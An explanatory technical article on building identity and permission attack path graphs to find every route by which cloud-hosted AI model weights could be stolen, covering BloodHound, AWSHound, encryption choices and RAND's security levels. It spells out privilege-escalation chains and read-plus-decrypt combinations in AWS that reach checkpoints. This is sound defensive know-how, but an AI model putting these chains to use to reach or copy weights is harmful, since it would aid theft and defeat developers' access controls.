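# Identity and permission attack path graphs for cloud-hosted model weights

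## What an attack path graph shows and where the method came from

An attack path graph records which accounts, groups, machines and services in a computer network can take control of which others. A program can search the graph for routes from any starting point to something worth stealing. Security engineers developed the method for company networks that run Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and computers, and later extended it to cloud platforms. At a company that develops AI models, the things worth stealing include the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. A developer that keeps its weights in rented cloud storage relies on many permissions to control who can read them, and nobody can judge those permissions reliably by checking them one at a time.

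A hypothetical developer, the example lab, trains its models on a commercial cloud and stores checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during or after training. One of its data engineers can edit the reporting function, a small program that turns test results into weekly charts. The function runs under the evaluation role. (A role is an identity with no fixed owner that people or programs take on temporarily.) The evaluation role can read checkpoints because testing a model requires loading it. Each of these permissions is reasonable, but together they let anyone who controls the engineer's account change the function so that it reads a checkpoint. This route has three hops, from the engineer's account to the function, from the function to the role, and from the role to the checkpoint. A reviewer who lists the identities with read access to checkpoints will see only the last hop,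 and so will find the evaluation role but not the engineer.

People who hunt for real chains describe them in much the same way. SpecterOps is the security company behind BloodHound, the best-known program for drawing these graphs. Its *AWSHound* (2026) introduces a data collector for Amazon Web Services (AWS). It describes nearly every real AWS path its author has worked on as a series of hops that are uninteresting individually, and gives this as the reason such paths survive policy reviews. Kohler (2026), in *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*, works through a similar case, in which no single policy gives a development account access to production. A build pipeline's identity in that account can modify a function, the function runs under a more privileged role, and that role can take on a deployment role in another account that ultimately reaches production.

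### Nodes, edges, paths and reachability

In the example lab's graph, the engineer's account, the reporting function, the evaluation role and the checkpoint are nodes. A directed edge is an arrow from one node to another, and it means that whoever controls the first node also controls the second. Because a file cannot act, an arrow to a file means access to it. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon built a graph from three kinds of node (machines, accounts and security groups) in *Heat-ray*, an early Microsoft paper on the method. In their illustration, Alice has logged in to her desktop, so the desktop can do whatever her account can do. Alice belongs to a project group that administers a test machine. A path of three edges therefore leads from the desktop, through Alice's account and the group, to the test machine.

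A path is a sequence of edges in which each edge starts where the previous one ended. Node B is reachable from node A if at least one path leads from A to B, and an attacker who takes over A can in principle take over every node reachable from it. Transitive access is access gained through such a path without a direct grant. Removing Alice from the project group deletes one edge, so the test machine is no longer reachable from her desktop unless another path remains.

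A search can run forwards from a stolen laptop to find everything the thief could go on to control, or backwards from a checkpoint to find every node from which someone could reach the weights. The backward search is usually more useful to a developer worried about theft.

Checking whether one node can reach another takes little computation, but listing every path between them is infeasible in a large network. For example, suppose ten stages of three nodes each lie between an account and a checkpoint, and every node has an edge to all three nodes of the next stage. There are then 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, paths, but a reachability search needs to visit each of the thirty nodes only once. In SpecterOps' *Episode 14* (2026), a podcast on BloodHound's tenth anniversary, the tool's creators recall that their early attempts to extract every path at client companies either ran for eight or nine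 hours or crashed. They made progress once they started at the most valuable nodes and traced the edges backwards.

### Access graphs and attack path graphs

Many organizations already have an access graph, which looks similar to an attack path graph. It records which principals hold which permissions on which resources. A principal is any identity that can receive permissions, such as a user, a role, a service or an AI agent. Auditors use access graphs to check that each person's permissions match their job. SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) distinguishes attack graphs from access graphs because they model control over identities as well as resources.

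An access graph and an attack path graph can be built from largely the same data. At the example lab, an access graph would contain the engineer's right to edit the reporting function and the evaluation role's right to read checkpoints, but not the inference that someone who can edit a program can act as the role it runs under. An attack path graph consists of such inferences, each based on something attackers are known to do. It also needs finer detail, because the right to change one particular field of a user's record can be enough to impersonate that user. An access graph that records only broad categories such as "can modify" will not show this.

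SpecterOps' report describes networks from its consulting work in which every ordinary user had administrator rights on every workstation, sometimes for years. Nobody noticed because the users never used those rights. The report also describes a flaw in ESXi, VMware's software for running many virtual machines on one physical host. ESXi hosts joined to an Active Directory domain gave full control to any group named "ESX Admins", whoever had created it. Microsoft disclosed the flaw in July 2024. VMware fixed it in ESXi 8.0 Update 3 but offered only a workaround for version 7.0. Where the group existed, it might have a few administrators as members, but SpecterOps found paths to it from groups as broad as all logged-in users.

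SpecterOps sells software that draws attack path graphs, and the report gives no count of how many clients had these problems, so the cases show that such paths occur, but not how often. The distinction doesn't depend on the vendor, since Dunagan and colleagues had already built on it. Access graphs are still useful because someone has to decide whether the evaluation role *should* read every checkpoint, and a path search can't determine that.

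### Active Directory in brief

According to *Joint Guidance*, a notice from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, Active Directory is the world's most widely used system for authenticating and authorizing users on company networks. It stores user accounts, computer entries, and groups. A group passes its permissions to its members, including the members of any group inside it, so a person may hold rights through several layers of membership that nobody remembers setting up. A domain is a set of accounts and machines managed together. Members of the Domain Admins group control the whole domain, while a local administrator controls a single machine.

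The least obvious edge comes from login sessions. When a user logs in, the machine keeps material that lets it act for them, so they do not have to type a password each time they open a remote file. An attacker who administers the machine may be able to use that material, so the edge runs from the machine to the user, although most people would describe the relationship the other way round. This edge is also less certain than group membership. According to the documentation for an older version of BloodHound, a session does not guarantee usable credentials, and a session seen at collection time may have ended before an attacker arrives.

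Andy Robbins, one of BloodHound's creators, says in SpecterOps' *Episode 13* (2026) that domain administrator rights are a means to an attacker's goal rather than the goal itself, though many published attack paths end there. The client firms that hired his team to attack them chose an objective, such as a payroll system, and gaining those rights was a convenient step toward it. At the example lab, the objective is the checkpoints, and a path that reaches them without passing through any administrator matters as much as one that does.

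### Cloud identity at Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Cloud providers run their own identity systems to control access to rented storage, machines and programs. A policy is a written rule that allows or refuses certain actions on certain resources. In AWS, a user is a long-lived identity with its own credentials. A role has no credentials of its own, and its trust policy specifies who may assume it. The trust policy on the example lab's evaluation role lets the cloud service that runs functions assume it, so the reporting function can act as that role.

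Microsoft, Amazon and Google arrange these parts differently, and even the word "role" changes its meaning between them.

| | Microsoft Entra ID and Azure | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where identities live | In a tenant, the customer's directory, apart from the subscriptions that hold machines and storage | Inside accounts, of which a large customer may have thousands | People in a Google directory, service accounts inside projects |
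| What "role" means | A named bundle of permissions | An identity that others take on | A named bundle of permissions |
| What software usually runs as | A service principal | A role | A service account |
| A common way for one principal to act as another | Control of an application, and with it the application's service principal | A role's trust policy | A grant on a service account, or on the project, folder or organization above it |

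From here on, "role" has Amazon's meaning unless another provider's name goes with it.

These differences affect where attack paths form. An AWS permission can depend on policies attached to the principal, the resource and the whole organization. Kohler argues that with hundreds of accounts, nobody can work out the combined result by reading the policies. Azure AD, now called Entra ID, has three separate systems for managing identity and access, according to a SpecterOps press release (2022). In Google Cloud, grants pass down from organization to folder to project, so permission to impersonate service accounts, if granted on a project, covers every service account in it.

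A provider's design can also prevent attack paths. Active Directory has built-in groups that contain everyone, and administrators regularly give those groups rights they should not have. In the second anniversary podcast, Robbins credits Microsoft with leaving such a group out of Entra ID, which he believes prevented many of the worst paths.

### From the identity snowball to AI agents

The idea predates current tools. In 2009, Dunagan and colleagues coined the term "identity snowball attack" for an intrusion that begins with one machine, uses the identities of the people logged in to it to take over more machines, and repeats. They studied an organization with several hundred thousand users and machines, and found that an attacker who compromised almost any machine could then compromise many others. They attributed this to the number of permissions granted, because large organizations had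 no way to notice when locally reasonable decisions added up to an unacceptable risk. Their system, Heat-ray, also proposed which permissions to remove. Robbins (2022), in *Introducing BloodHound 4.1*, lists Heat-ray first among BloodHound's predecessors, ahead of Airbus's BTA (2013) and Active Directory Control Paths (2014).

BloodHound grew out of frustration with finding attack paths by hand. Robbins, Will Schroeder and Rohan Vazarkar were consultants whom companies paid to break in, and they spent days or weeks chaining together paths of eight or ten hops. Robbins adapted an existing script for Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest path in a graph, but it needed gigabytes of memory for a network of a thousand machines. A friend told him that any graph database could handle the problem. The three released BloodHound at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2016, according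 to the abstract of their talk, *Six Degrees of Domain Admin* (DEF CON, 2016), and Robbins's *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack* (2017). The first version had three kinds of node (users, groups and computers) and three kinds of edge (membership, administrator rights and sessions). At that time, any ordinary domain user could collect most of the data, which was a large part of the appeal for an attacker.

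The next big expansion added permissions over directory objects, such as the right to reset another user's password. Schroeder recalls that it multiplied the number of edge types by five to ten. To release it, the team left out rules that deny access, which they had rarely seen in their clients' networks. Robbins says that such early choices still cause problems for the project. The results from any graph of this kind can be no better than its makers' decisions about which relationships to model.

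BloodHound began covering the cloud in November 2020, when *Introducing BloodHound 4.0* (Robbins, 2020) announced ten new node types and fourteen new edges for Azure and acknowledged earlier tools, including Leron Gray's Stormspotter. The new version could find paths that started in a company's own Active Directory, passed through Azure and returned to a machine that no purely local path reached. For AWS, the security firm NCC Group had a graph tool called Principal Mapper. *Tool Release* (Steringer, 2021) describes the March 2021 version, which simulated AWS policies on the user's own computer and took organization-wide limits into account. The tool's basic edge, an arrow from one principal to another, meant that the first could authenticate as the second.

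Extending BloodHound to other platforms was slow because its developers had written Active Directory's structure into the code. Schroeder spent about four months adding GitHub, the code-hosting service, by hand. In 2025 SpecterOps released OpenGraph, which lets anyone define new kinds of node and edge. SpecterOps' *Beyond AD. Beyond Azure. Beyond Limits* presents it as a way to model any platform, including a company's internal tools. This matters for AI developers, who often build their own systems for scheduling training runs.

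Commercial extensions followed in 2026. Kohler (2026), in *BloodHound Enterprise Expands Beyond Microsoft*, announced support for GitHub, the login provider Okta, and Jamf, which manages fleets of Apple computers. In early testing, one client found that any employee with an Okta-provisioned account could take over critical code repositories and, through them, highly privileged AWS roles that its build pipelines used. In July, Kohler announced support for AWS and Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's identity system for AI agents. Agents are awkward to treat as principals because they often act with someone else's permissions. In one of his examples, a low-privileged employee invokes an agent that reaches sensitive resources with the credentials of the colleague who built it.

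Kohler is SpecterOps' chief product officer. The company gives away BloodHound's community edition and has sold an enterprise version since 2021, so it benefits if the problem appears urgent. Outside accounts agree that the tools work and that intruders know this. Vannier, Besnard and Boisset (2024), who built a different Active Directory auditing tool, describe BloodHound in *AD Miner* as excellent but mostly offensive. Palo Alto Networks' *IAM-Deescalate helps mitigate privilege escalation risk in AWS identity and access management* describes a defensive tool that uses Principal Mapper's graph to find every edge from an ordinary AWS principal to an administrator.

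The same company's threat research group, Unit 42, has documented attackers running AzureHound, BloodHound's collector for Azure, on machines they have broken into. One of them, the Iranian-backed group Curious Serpens, used it to explore a target's Entra ID. An intruder needs few privileges for this. When Robbins released AzureHound, any user who could log in to a Microsoft tenant could by default read its users, groups, administrator roles and applications, though not the subscriptions that hold machines and storage. If the example lab's tenant has similar settings, a thief with one employee's password can build much of the attack path graph on the first day.

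## Defining the target: copies of the weights and the keys that decrypt them

A backward search has to start from the weights, and a developer keeps them in many places. Checkpoints sit in a storage bucket, a named container for files in the cloud. Training machines hold a copy in memory while they run, and so do inference servers, which use the finished model to answer requests. Backup jobs make further copies. A thief needs only one of these copies, so a graph whose only target is the main bucket will miss the paths to the others.

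The research organization RAND (2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, including finding an extra copy that nobody has secured properly. Extra copies can be deliberate, such as a research team's local copy, or accidental, such as checkpoints left over from training or a temporary copy that a researcher forgot to delete. RAND's examples come from other industries. Attackers got Uber's user data from database backups kept outside its production systems, under weaker security. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of internal data, including workstation backups containing passwords and keys, because an access token covered more storage than intended.

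Weights can at least be listed. They are files, and a leading model's files run to terabytes, so they are hard to overlook in a search of the company's storage. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applies RAND's method to research know-how, which is harder to list because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories and generally has no single digital form.

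### Listing the copies and the ways to reach them

RAND names five environments in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public service, and deployments that another organization runs on its own machines. These make a reasonable checklist for the engineer building the graph, who asks where the files are in each environment, which machines load them, and which automatic processes copy them.

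| Copy | Where it is | How a principal could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | A storage bucket, and the memory and disks of training machines | Read the file, rewrite the bucket's policy, or run code on a training machine |
| Evaluation copy | A second bucket, or the disk of a test machine | Read the file, or change the code that a test job runs |
| Inference copy | The disks and memory of inference servers | Run code on a server, or administer it |
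| Backup | A backup store, often in a separate account | Restore the backup to a readable place, or rewrite the store's policy |
| Replica | A bucket in another region or account | Read it under that bucket's own policy, or redirect the replication |
| Disk snapshot | The provider's store of saved disks | Make a new disk from it, or share it with another account |

Only a few of these routes involve permission to read a checkpoint. An administrator who cannot read the bucket but can edit its policy can add the missing permission, so the graph needs an edge from that administrator to the bucket. Someone who can run code on an inference server doesn't need access to the bucket, because the server has already loaded the weights. Sharing a machine can also be enough. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw revealed in January 2024 that let one program read what another had left in GPU memory, possibly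 including weights.

A disk snapshot is a saved copy of everything on a virtual disk at one moment. Engineers routinely take snapshots so they can rebuild failed machines. If the disk held a checkpoint, so does the snapshot, and the snapshot's permissions are separate from the bucket's. Infrastructure staff often have permission to copy snapshots, though nobody thinks of them as having access to models.

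To represent all this simply in the graph, an engineer can give each copy its own node and draw an edge from every copy to a single node called "weights". One backward search from that node then covers the whole inventory. When somebody finds a forgotten copy, the engineer adds a node for it and reruns the search.

The inventory should include compressed and partial copies. Developers can store each weight in fewer bits, and RAND notes that models still perform decently at 4 bits per weight. A 4-bit copy takes a quarter of the space of a 16-bit original, so a search for files of the original's size would miss it. RAND also warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities in some designs, though it treats this as uncertain.

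### Why encryption changes the target

Encryption at rest stores data in a form that is unreadable without a key. Whether it changes who can steal the weights depends on where the encryption happens and whose permission the system checks before decrypting.

With server-side encryption, the cloud provider encrypts each file as it arrives and decrypts it for any authorized reader. According to AWS documentation, Amazon's storage service, S3, has done this automatically for every new file since January 2023, using keys that S3 manages. This default protects against disk theft but not against a principal with permission to read the file.

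A customer can instead choose a key held in a key-management service, the cloud service that stores encryption keys and controls who may decrypt with them. S3 then encrypts each file with a data key, the key-management service encrypts that data key, and S3 stores the encrypted data key beside the file. To return the file, S3 gets the data key decrypted by the key-management service, uses it to decrypt the file and discards it. According to an AWS support article, S3 verifies that the user or role making the request may itself decrypt with the chosen key. A principal therefore needs permission both to read the file and to use that key.

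Under this arrangement, an attacker who controls one principal with read permission and another with decrypt permission cannot simply combine them. S3 refuses the reader's request without handing over even the encrypted file, so the principal with decrypt permission has nothing to decrypt. The attacker would have to find a further edge, such as the right to edit the key's policy. (How AWS evaluates key policies comes up in the section on denials and conditions.)

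The rule applies only to AWS. With a customer-managed key on Google Cloud, a built-in identity called a service agent decrypts the files, and people read them as they would without the key. Microsoft describes a similar design for Azure, where the storage account's own identity has permission to unlock the key. On both platforms, read permission alone is enough to get the weights. The customer can stop everyone from reading the files by disabling the key, but until then the key doesn't reduce the number of principals that can read them. An engineer who applies the AWS rule to Google Cloud or Azure will therefore undercount the principals that can read the weights.

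With client-side encryption, the developer encrypts the weights before uploading them, and S3 plays no part in decrypting them, as AWS's *Protecting data by using client-side encryption* explains. This keeps the readable weights away from the provider's storage service, which matters for the later discussion of provider staff. However, any principal with read permission can now download the encrypted file. An attacker can get the file through one compromised principal and the key through another, then decrypt the weights elsewhere. AWS also notes that customers can keep the key material outside AWS, in which case a graph built only from AWS data will not show who controls it.

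These differences change the search. Let R be the set of principals that can read the files and D the set that can decrypt with the key. For any set X, let B(X) be every node from which an attacker can reach at least one member of X, including the members themselves. The nodes from which an attacker can obtain the stored weights are then:

- B(R) with S3's default encryption, or with a customer-managed key on Google Cloud or Azure
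- B(R ∩ D) with server-side encryption under a customer's key on AWS
- B(R) ∩ B(D) with client-side encryption

The client-side set always contains the AWS server-side set and can be larger. Suppose a help-desk worker can reset the passwords of two colleagues, one who can only read and one who can only decrypt. The worker is in the client-side set because they can gain both permissions, but is in the server-side set only if some path leads to a single principal that has both. Most path-finding tools look for a route to one node, so for client-side encryption the engineer must run two searches and compare the results.

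None of this applies to weights in a machine's memory, since the machine has to decrypt them before it can use them.

### The example lab's starting state

The example lab keeps its checkpoints in one S3 bucket, with server-side encryption under its own key. Fourteen principals have permission to read the bucket and nine have permission to decrypt with the key. Six have both permissions: four service roles (training, evaluation, inference and backup) and two storage administrators.

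That leaves eight principals that can only read and three that can only decrypt, so seventeen have at least one of the permissions. Under the lab's current encryption, an attacker who wants to download a checkpoint has to control one of the six that have both. If the lab had kept S3's default encryption, controlling any of the fourteen readers would be enough. If it switched to client-side encryption without changing any permissions, the attacker would need to control either any one of the six or any of the 24 pairs of a read-only principal and a decrypt-only one.

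AWS requires decrypt permission for multipart uploads, in which a program sends a large file in pieces, as well as for downloads. The training role, which mainly writes checkpoints, therefore needs decrypt permission if it uploads them this way, even if it never reads one back. The lab could remove the role's read permission instead, provided training jobs never have to resume from a saved checkpoint.

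The lab also has to check which key encrypts each file, because files in the same bucket can use different keys. If an upload doesn't specify a key and the bucket has no default key, AWS may use one from the uploader's account. The list of nine principals would then be wrong for that file.

The six include only principals that hold both permissions directly, so the data engineer with a path through the evaluation role isn't among them. A later section counts everyone who can reach the six.

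### What RAND asks at each security level

RAND's framework has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the last. Many of its measures concern buildings, hardware and staff vetting. The table shows its measures for copies, keys and access.

| Level | Attackers | Copies and keys | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights and keep them mainly with standard cloud providers | Relevant groups of employees, with a log of each access |
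| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Keep weights only on servers and all keys in a key-management system; block stray copies or search for them regularly | Relevant employees, including the whole development team |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Use a few centrally managed locations; several people approve each new full copy | Limits of 100, 50 and 20 people for different kinds of access |
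| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups | Keep weights in physically separate setups, with keys inside protected hardware where available | Simple, specialized hardware on every connection, with a limit on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use a fully isolated network or purpose-built secure devices | Nobody works on the system alone |

RAND recommends centralizing copies of the weights starting at SL2, and treats this as a precondition for many other controls. At SL2, it also recommends that the security team track which people, devices, services and roles have access to which resources, in effect keeping an access graph.

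At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Nobody, including authorized staff, may read the files directly outside the isolated network. The example lab's two storage administrators are within the limit of 20, but they can download and decrypt a checkpoint from an ordinary account, so the lab does not meet SL3.

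These limits count only authorized people, and attack paths to their accounts can undermine a control that seems strong. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might get an output quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. A one-terabyte model stored at 16 bits per weight shrinks to 250 gigabytes at 4 bits. A thief with one account would need more than twenty years to extract it, but one who reached all 50 accounts through a shared administrator would need five months. The protection from the quota therefore depends on how well the accounts are separated, which a path search can test.

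RAND based the framework on interviews with about thirty security and AI specialists and says it is a rough guide, not a standard. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more about each higher level. They particularly disputed how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND judged SL5 unachievable in 2024. Many of the 38 attack methods RAND lists, such as bribery, armed break-ins and copying a model's behavior through repeated queries, do not require a chain of cloud permissions, so an attack path graph will not show them.

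### What Anthropic says about access to its weights

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its controls in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), when it first applied that standard. According to that report, an employee who needs access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person. The access expires automatically. The company also restricted where it stores weights and began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, though it called those limits preliminary.

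On a page updated in July 2026, Anthropic says it protects its models with two-party controls, validation of each user's access and multifactor authentication. It runs internal evaluations on its own infrastructure and gives outside evaluators access through its API. An evaluator who only sends queries doesn't need a copy of the weights, so the inventory doesn't have to include copies held by these outside evaluators.

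Both accounts come from the company itself. The 2025 report describes the two-party rule as covering employees who ask for access. Training jobs and inference servers have to load weights without a person approving each read, and such service roles make up four of the six principals with full access at the example lab. An approval rule for staff would not close the data engineer's path through the evaluation role.

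The 2025 standard also leaves out insiders who already have access to systems that process weights, or who can request it. But it covers criminal groups that break in from outside and take over such a person's account. The attack path graph has the same edges in both cases, so the example lab can use it to see what someone could do with either storage administrator's account, whether that person is the administrator or an intruder.

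## Collecting identities and drawing the edges

To build an attack path graph, an engineer runs a collector that reads the cloud's settings, works out what each principal can do, and writes the results as nodes and edges. The engineer then loads these into a graph database to search them. AWSHound, the free AWS collector that SpecterOps released in August 2026, produces the nodes and edges, and BloodHound loads and searches them. AWSHound is a useful example because SpecterOps has published its edge model, its gaps and the figures from a large run.

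### Reading every account

AWSHound contacts AWS only while collecting data, and it changes nothing. One request returns an account's users, groups, roles, trust policies and permission policies. Further requests cover storage buckets, encryption keys, virtual machines, functions and other services.

To cover a whole organization, the engineer normally runs AWSHound from the management account, which sits above the customer's other accounts. The program lists the active accounts and assumes a role with the same name in each. If it can't assume the role in one account, it logs the failure and moves on, so the run finishes normally with that account missing. If the example lab keeps its backups there, the graph will show no path to them.

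Other collectors have similar gaps. JupiterOne, which sells a cloud inventory tool, warns that AWS's mechanism for deploying one role to many accounts always skips the management account, even when the engineer selects the whole organization. An organization policy can also block a collector from particular services or regions, and JupiterOne tells customers to check the job logs for what its tool failed to read.

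Intruders usually have to collect data through whatever identity they have stolen. *SkyEye* (Nguyen, Ho and To, 2025) describes a tool for penetration testers and argues that collecting through one identity at a time misses paths that appear only when the tester combines the results from several. A defender can avoid this problem by giving the collector a role that can read every account's settings.

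### From policies to edges

The next stage runs offline. AWS policies often use wildcards, such as one that covers every storage action, so AWSHound first expands them into named actions using a built-in list. It then applies the ceilings and denials explained in the next section, and checks the resource's own policy where relevant. Each permission that remains is a capability, meaning that a specific principal can perform a specific action on a specific resource. Most edges in the graph record a capability.

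For the example lab's data engineer, AWSHound would draw one edge from the engineer to the reporting function and another from the function to the evaluation role. SpecterOps calls this pair one of the shortest routes in AWS from permission to deploy code to acting as a role. A third edge, from the role to the checkpoint bucket, shows that the role can read the bucket.

AWSHound has 156 kinds of edge, but path search follows only the 36 that are traversable. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* defines an edge as traversable if whoever controls the starting node can take enough control of the end node to use its outgoing edges. Engineers can still query the other 120 kinds in the graph.

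The edge for a role's trust policy is among those 120. In AWSHound's model, a principal named in the trust policy also needs its own permission to assume the role, and AWSHound draws a separate, traversable edge when both conditions hold. The trust edge still helps an auditor list every outside account that a role trusts, whether or not anyone there can assume the role today. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026), which announces the company's commercial collector, points out that trusting an account can mean trusting every principal in it, including ones created after the policy.

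Requiring both conditions can miss a path because, within a single account, AWS lets a trust policy grant access by itself if it names a particular user or role. An engineer should set up one such case in a test account and check whether the edge appears.

### Edges that combine several permissions

Some takeovers require several permissions at once. For example, a principal that can create roles, attach policies to them and assume them can become an administrator of the account. It creates a role that trusts the principal, attaches an administrator policy to the role and then assumes it. One of these permissions alone may not be enough, because a new role has no permissions, attaching a policy helps only if the attacker can use the role, and an attacker can assume only a role that trusts them.

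AWSHound turns the combination into one traversable edge from the principal to the account and records on that edge which policies supplied each part. It also makes the edge from an account to its contents traversable, so that a search can continue past the account.

An edge in BloodHound joins only two nodes, so when an attack needs two permissions, the collector has to combine them beforehand. In Active Directory, for example, two permissions that are harmless separately together let their holder copy the domain's password data. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (Sitharaman, Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a hypergraph, in which a single edge can join any number of nodes. The paper reports a tenfold speedup over a common alternative, but this comes from its own tests with 200 to 4,000 users.

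The example lab needs an edge that combines permission to read the bucket with permission to decrypt using the key. None of AWSHound's key edges is traversable, because decrypting something gives an attacker data but no new identity. (BloodHound's Azure model does let a path continue through the right to read keys from a vault.) A search that ends at the lab's bucket would at best find everyone who can reach one of the fourteen readers, including those who can't decrypt. Ending the search at the key would instead include those who can decrypt but can't read the bucket.

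OpenGraph lets the engineer define an edge called "can obtain checkpoint" and draw it from each principal that can both read the bucket and decrypt with its key. Six principals qualify. The rule should also cover principals that can read the bucket and rewrite the key's policy. AWSHound also records the permission to rewrite the policy, but again as an edge that path search ignores.

### Size of a published run

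SpecterOps reports that a run on an AWS organization with over 500 accounts produced about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges, or roughly 66 edges per node, in about 15 minutes of processing. Building the edges took 13 of those minutes, because each edge requires deciding whether AWS would allow the action. These are the builders' own figures from one run, and they don't measure how many of the edges were correct. SpecterOps asks users to report any path they don't believe, and considers those reports more useful than crash reports.

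### Searching the graph

The simplest way to find everyone who can reach the weights is breadth-first search, which works outward from the target one hop at a time. Let L<sub>0</sub> be the starting set, here the six principals that can both read and decrypt. The search builds each further layer from the one before:

L<sub>k+1</sub> = all nodes with a traversable edge into L<sub>k</sub> that are not in any earlier layer

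The procedure stops when a layer is empty. At the example lab, L<sub>1</sub> includes the reporting function and L<sub>2</sub> includes the data engineer. Together, the layers form the set B(R ∩ D) from the previous section.

The search processes each edge at most once, so even 10.5 million edges are manageable. The layer in which a node first appears is its shortest distance from the starting set, since the search finishes all the nodes at one distance before moving to the next. That distance counts hops but doesn't measure difficulty, so a two-hop path that depends on a rare condition may be harder to use than a five-hop path with no conditions.

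Engineers can click through paths in BloodHound or write queries in Cypher, a language for graph databases. Written queries have some traps:

- **Edge types.** The AWSHound announcement says that the shortest-path function ignores non-traversable edges, but the BloodHound manual from SpecterOps says that a query with no edge type specified can follow any type. An engineer should list the permitted types explicitly, or the result may include false paths.
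- **Misspelled names.** If a query contains a node or edge type that doesn't exist, BloodHound returns no matches instead of an error, which looks the same as a clean result.
- **Ties.** When several paths are equally short, the basic function returns one of them, so removing the path on the screen may leave others.

Node names can also differ between collectors. SpecterOps' *GH_CanAssumeIdentity*, which documents the edge from a GitHub repository to a cloud identity, uses "AWSRole" for the destination node, but AWSHound uses "AWS_Role". An engineer who loads data from both collectors should confirm that a known link between the two sets appears.

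### When a clean result means missing data

AWSHound's defaults suit someone looking for routes to administrator rights. Someone protecting weights has to change some of them and work around others.

The S3 collector is off by default because it is usually the slowest. Without it, the graph contains no checkpoint bucket, so a search for paths to one finds nothing. When on, it records at most 1,000 files per bucket, and users cannot change that limit. A developer that saves each checkpoint as thousands of files will find most of them missing from the graph, so it is safer to search for paths to the bucket than to any single file. Disk snapshots have no node, so the engineer has to add them from the inventory of copies.

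AWSHound also misses some access to encryption keys, because it evaluates access to a key only for principals in the key's own account. If the lab's backup role belongs to a separate account, the graph will show eight principals with decrypt permission instead of nine, and five with full access instead of six. AWSHound also draws no edge when it can't collect a key's policy. But when it lacks data about organization policies, it can't apply their permission limits, so it draws edges for access that AWS would block.

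Single sign-on has the largest effect on the count of people with access. Many companies let employees into AWS through IAM Identity Center, where an administrator assigns people to permission sets. AWS creates matching roles, and AWSHound collects the roles but not the assignments. If the lab's storage administrators sign in this way, a backward search will stop at their role without showing who can use it. The engineer has to export the assignments separately and add the missing edges.

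A few checks reveal most of these gaps:

- Compare the accounts in the graph with the organization's own list, and read the log for skipped ones.
- Count the nodes of each kind. A count of zero buckets means that storage collection was off.
- Compare the direct permissions with an independent list. The lab expects fourteen readers and nine principals that can decrypt. AWS offers an analyzer that identifies who inside an organization has access to selected resources.
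- Search for a path that certainly exists, such as the data engineer's. If the search doesn't return it, the graph is missing something.
- Repeat the search from an unrestricted BloodHound login. An optional feature of the paid edition hides parts of the graph from some users.

These checks find only omissions that someone thought to look for. AWSHound doesn't yet cover Amazon's services for container images, container workloads, software builds or hosted AI models, although SpecterOps plans to add all four.

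### How other collectors compare

Collectors differ most in whether they test permissions or only record them. Security Risk Advisors' *Pruning Garden Paths in AWS with Neph* criticizes tools for often checking a principal's own policies for a permission while ignoring explicit denials elsewhere.

| Collector | Covers | What it evaluates | Main gap for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWSHound | AWS | Policies on principals and resources, with ceilings and denials | Single sign-on assignments, keys across accounts |
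| Principal Mapper | AWS | Most of the same policy types, by local simulation | Paths run only between principals |
| Cartography | More than 30 platforms | Nothing; it records that a relationship exists | Cannot tell whether a permission works |
| AzureHound, with BloodHound | Entra ID and Azure | Roles, ownership, group membership and application permissions that give control | No edge specific to storage accounts |
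| Aurelian | AWS, Azure and Google Cloud | Privilege escalation, exposed secrets and public resources | Identity is one module among many |
| AWSHound's Kubernetes module | Amazon's managed Kubernetes | Who can grant themselves entry to a cluster, and which AWS roles its workloads can use | Permissions inside the cluster |

Principal Mapper can answer the lab's main question quite directly. If a user isn't allowed to read a stored file, the tool also checks whether the user could start a virtual machine under a role that can read it, according to DEF CON's *Principal Mapper (PMapper)* page. Steringer says the March 2021 version also stores the policies of S3 buckets and encryption keys. That version doesn't account for resource control policies, one of Amazon's two kinds of organization policy, because Amazon introduced them in 2024. SpecterOps says it hasn't tested how thorough the tool's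 evaluation is.

Cartography is better suited to questions that cross platforms. Its *AWS Schema* marks any account that a role trusts but the tool didn't collect, so the engineer has a list of accounts where paths may continue beyond the collected data.

Aurelian, from the security firm Praetorian, looks for privilege escalation in AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. SpecterOps, whose own tools overlap with Aurelian, describes it as broad rather than deep. Before relying on Aurelian, an engineer could grant a test account access to a Google Cloud folder and check whether the tool finds that the account can access every project in it.

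Kubernetes is software that runs programs in containers across a cluster of machines. AWSHound uses AWS settings to infer which AWS roles Kubernetes workloads can use. It never connects to the cluster, so it can't show which employees may start a workload that uses the evaluation role. Showing that requires a tool that reads the cluster itself, such as Datadog's KubeHound.

### Protecting the collector and the graph

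The collector is a principal that every account trusts, so it belongs in the graph. SpecterOps' example for collecting a whole organization uses a role with administrator rights that AWS creates in new member accounts. An intruder who took over a collector running under that role could access the checkpoints directly. A dedicated role with only the permissions that AWSHound's documentation lists as necessary avoids this.

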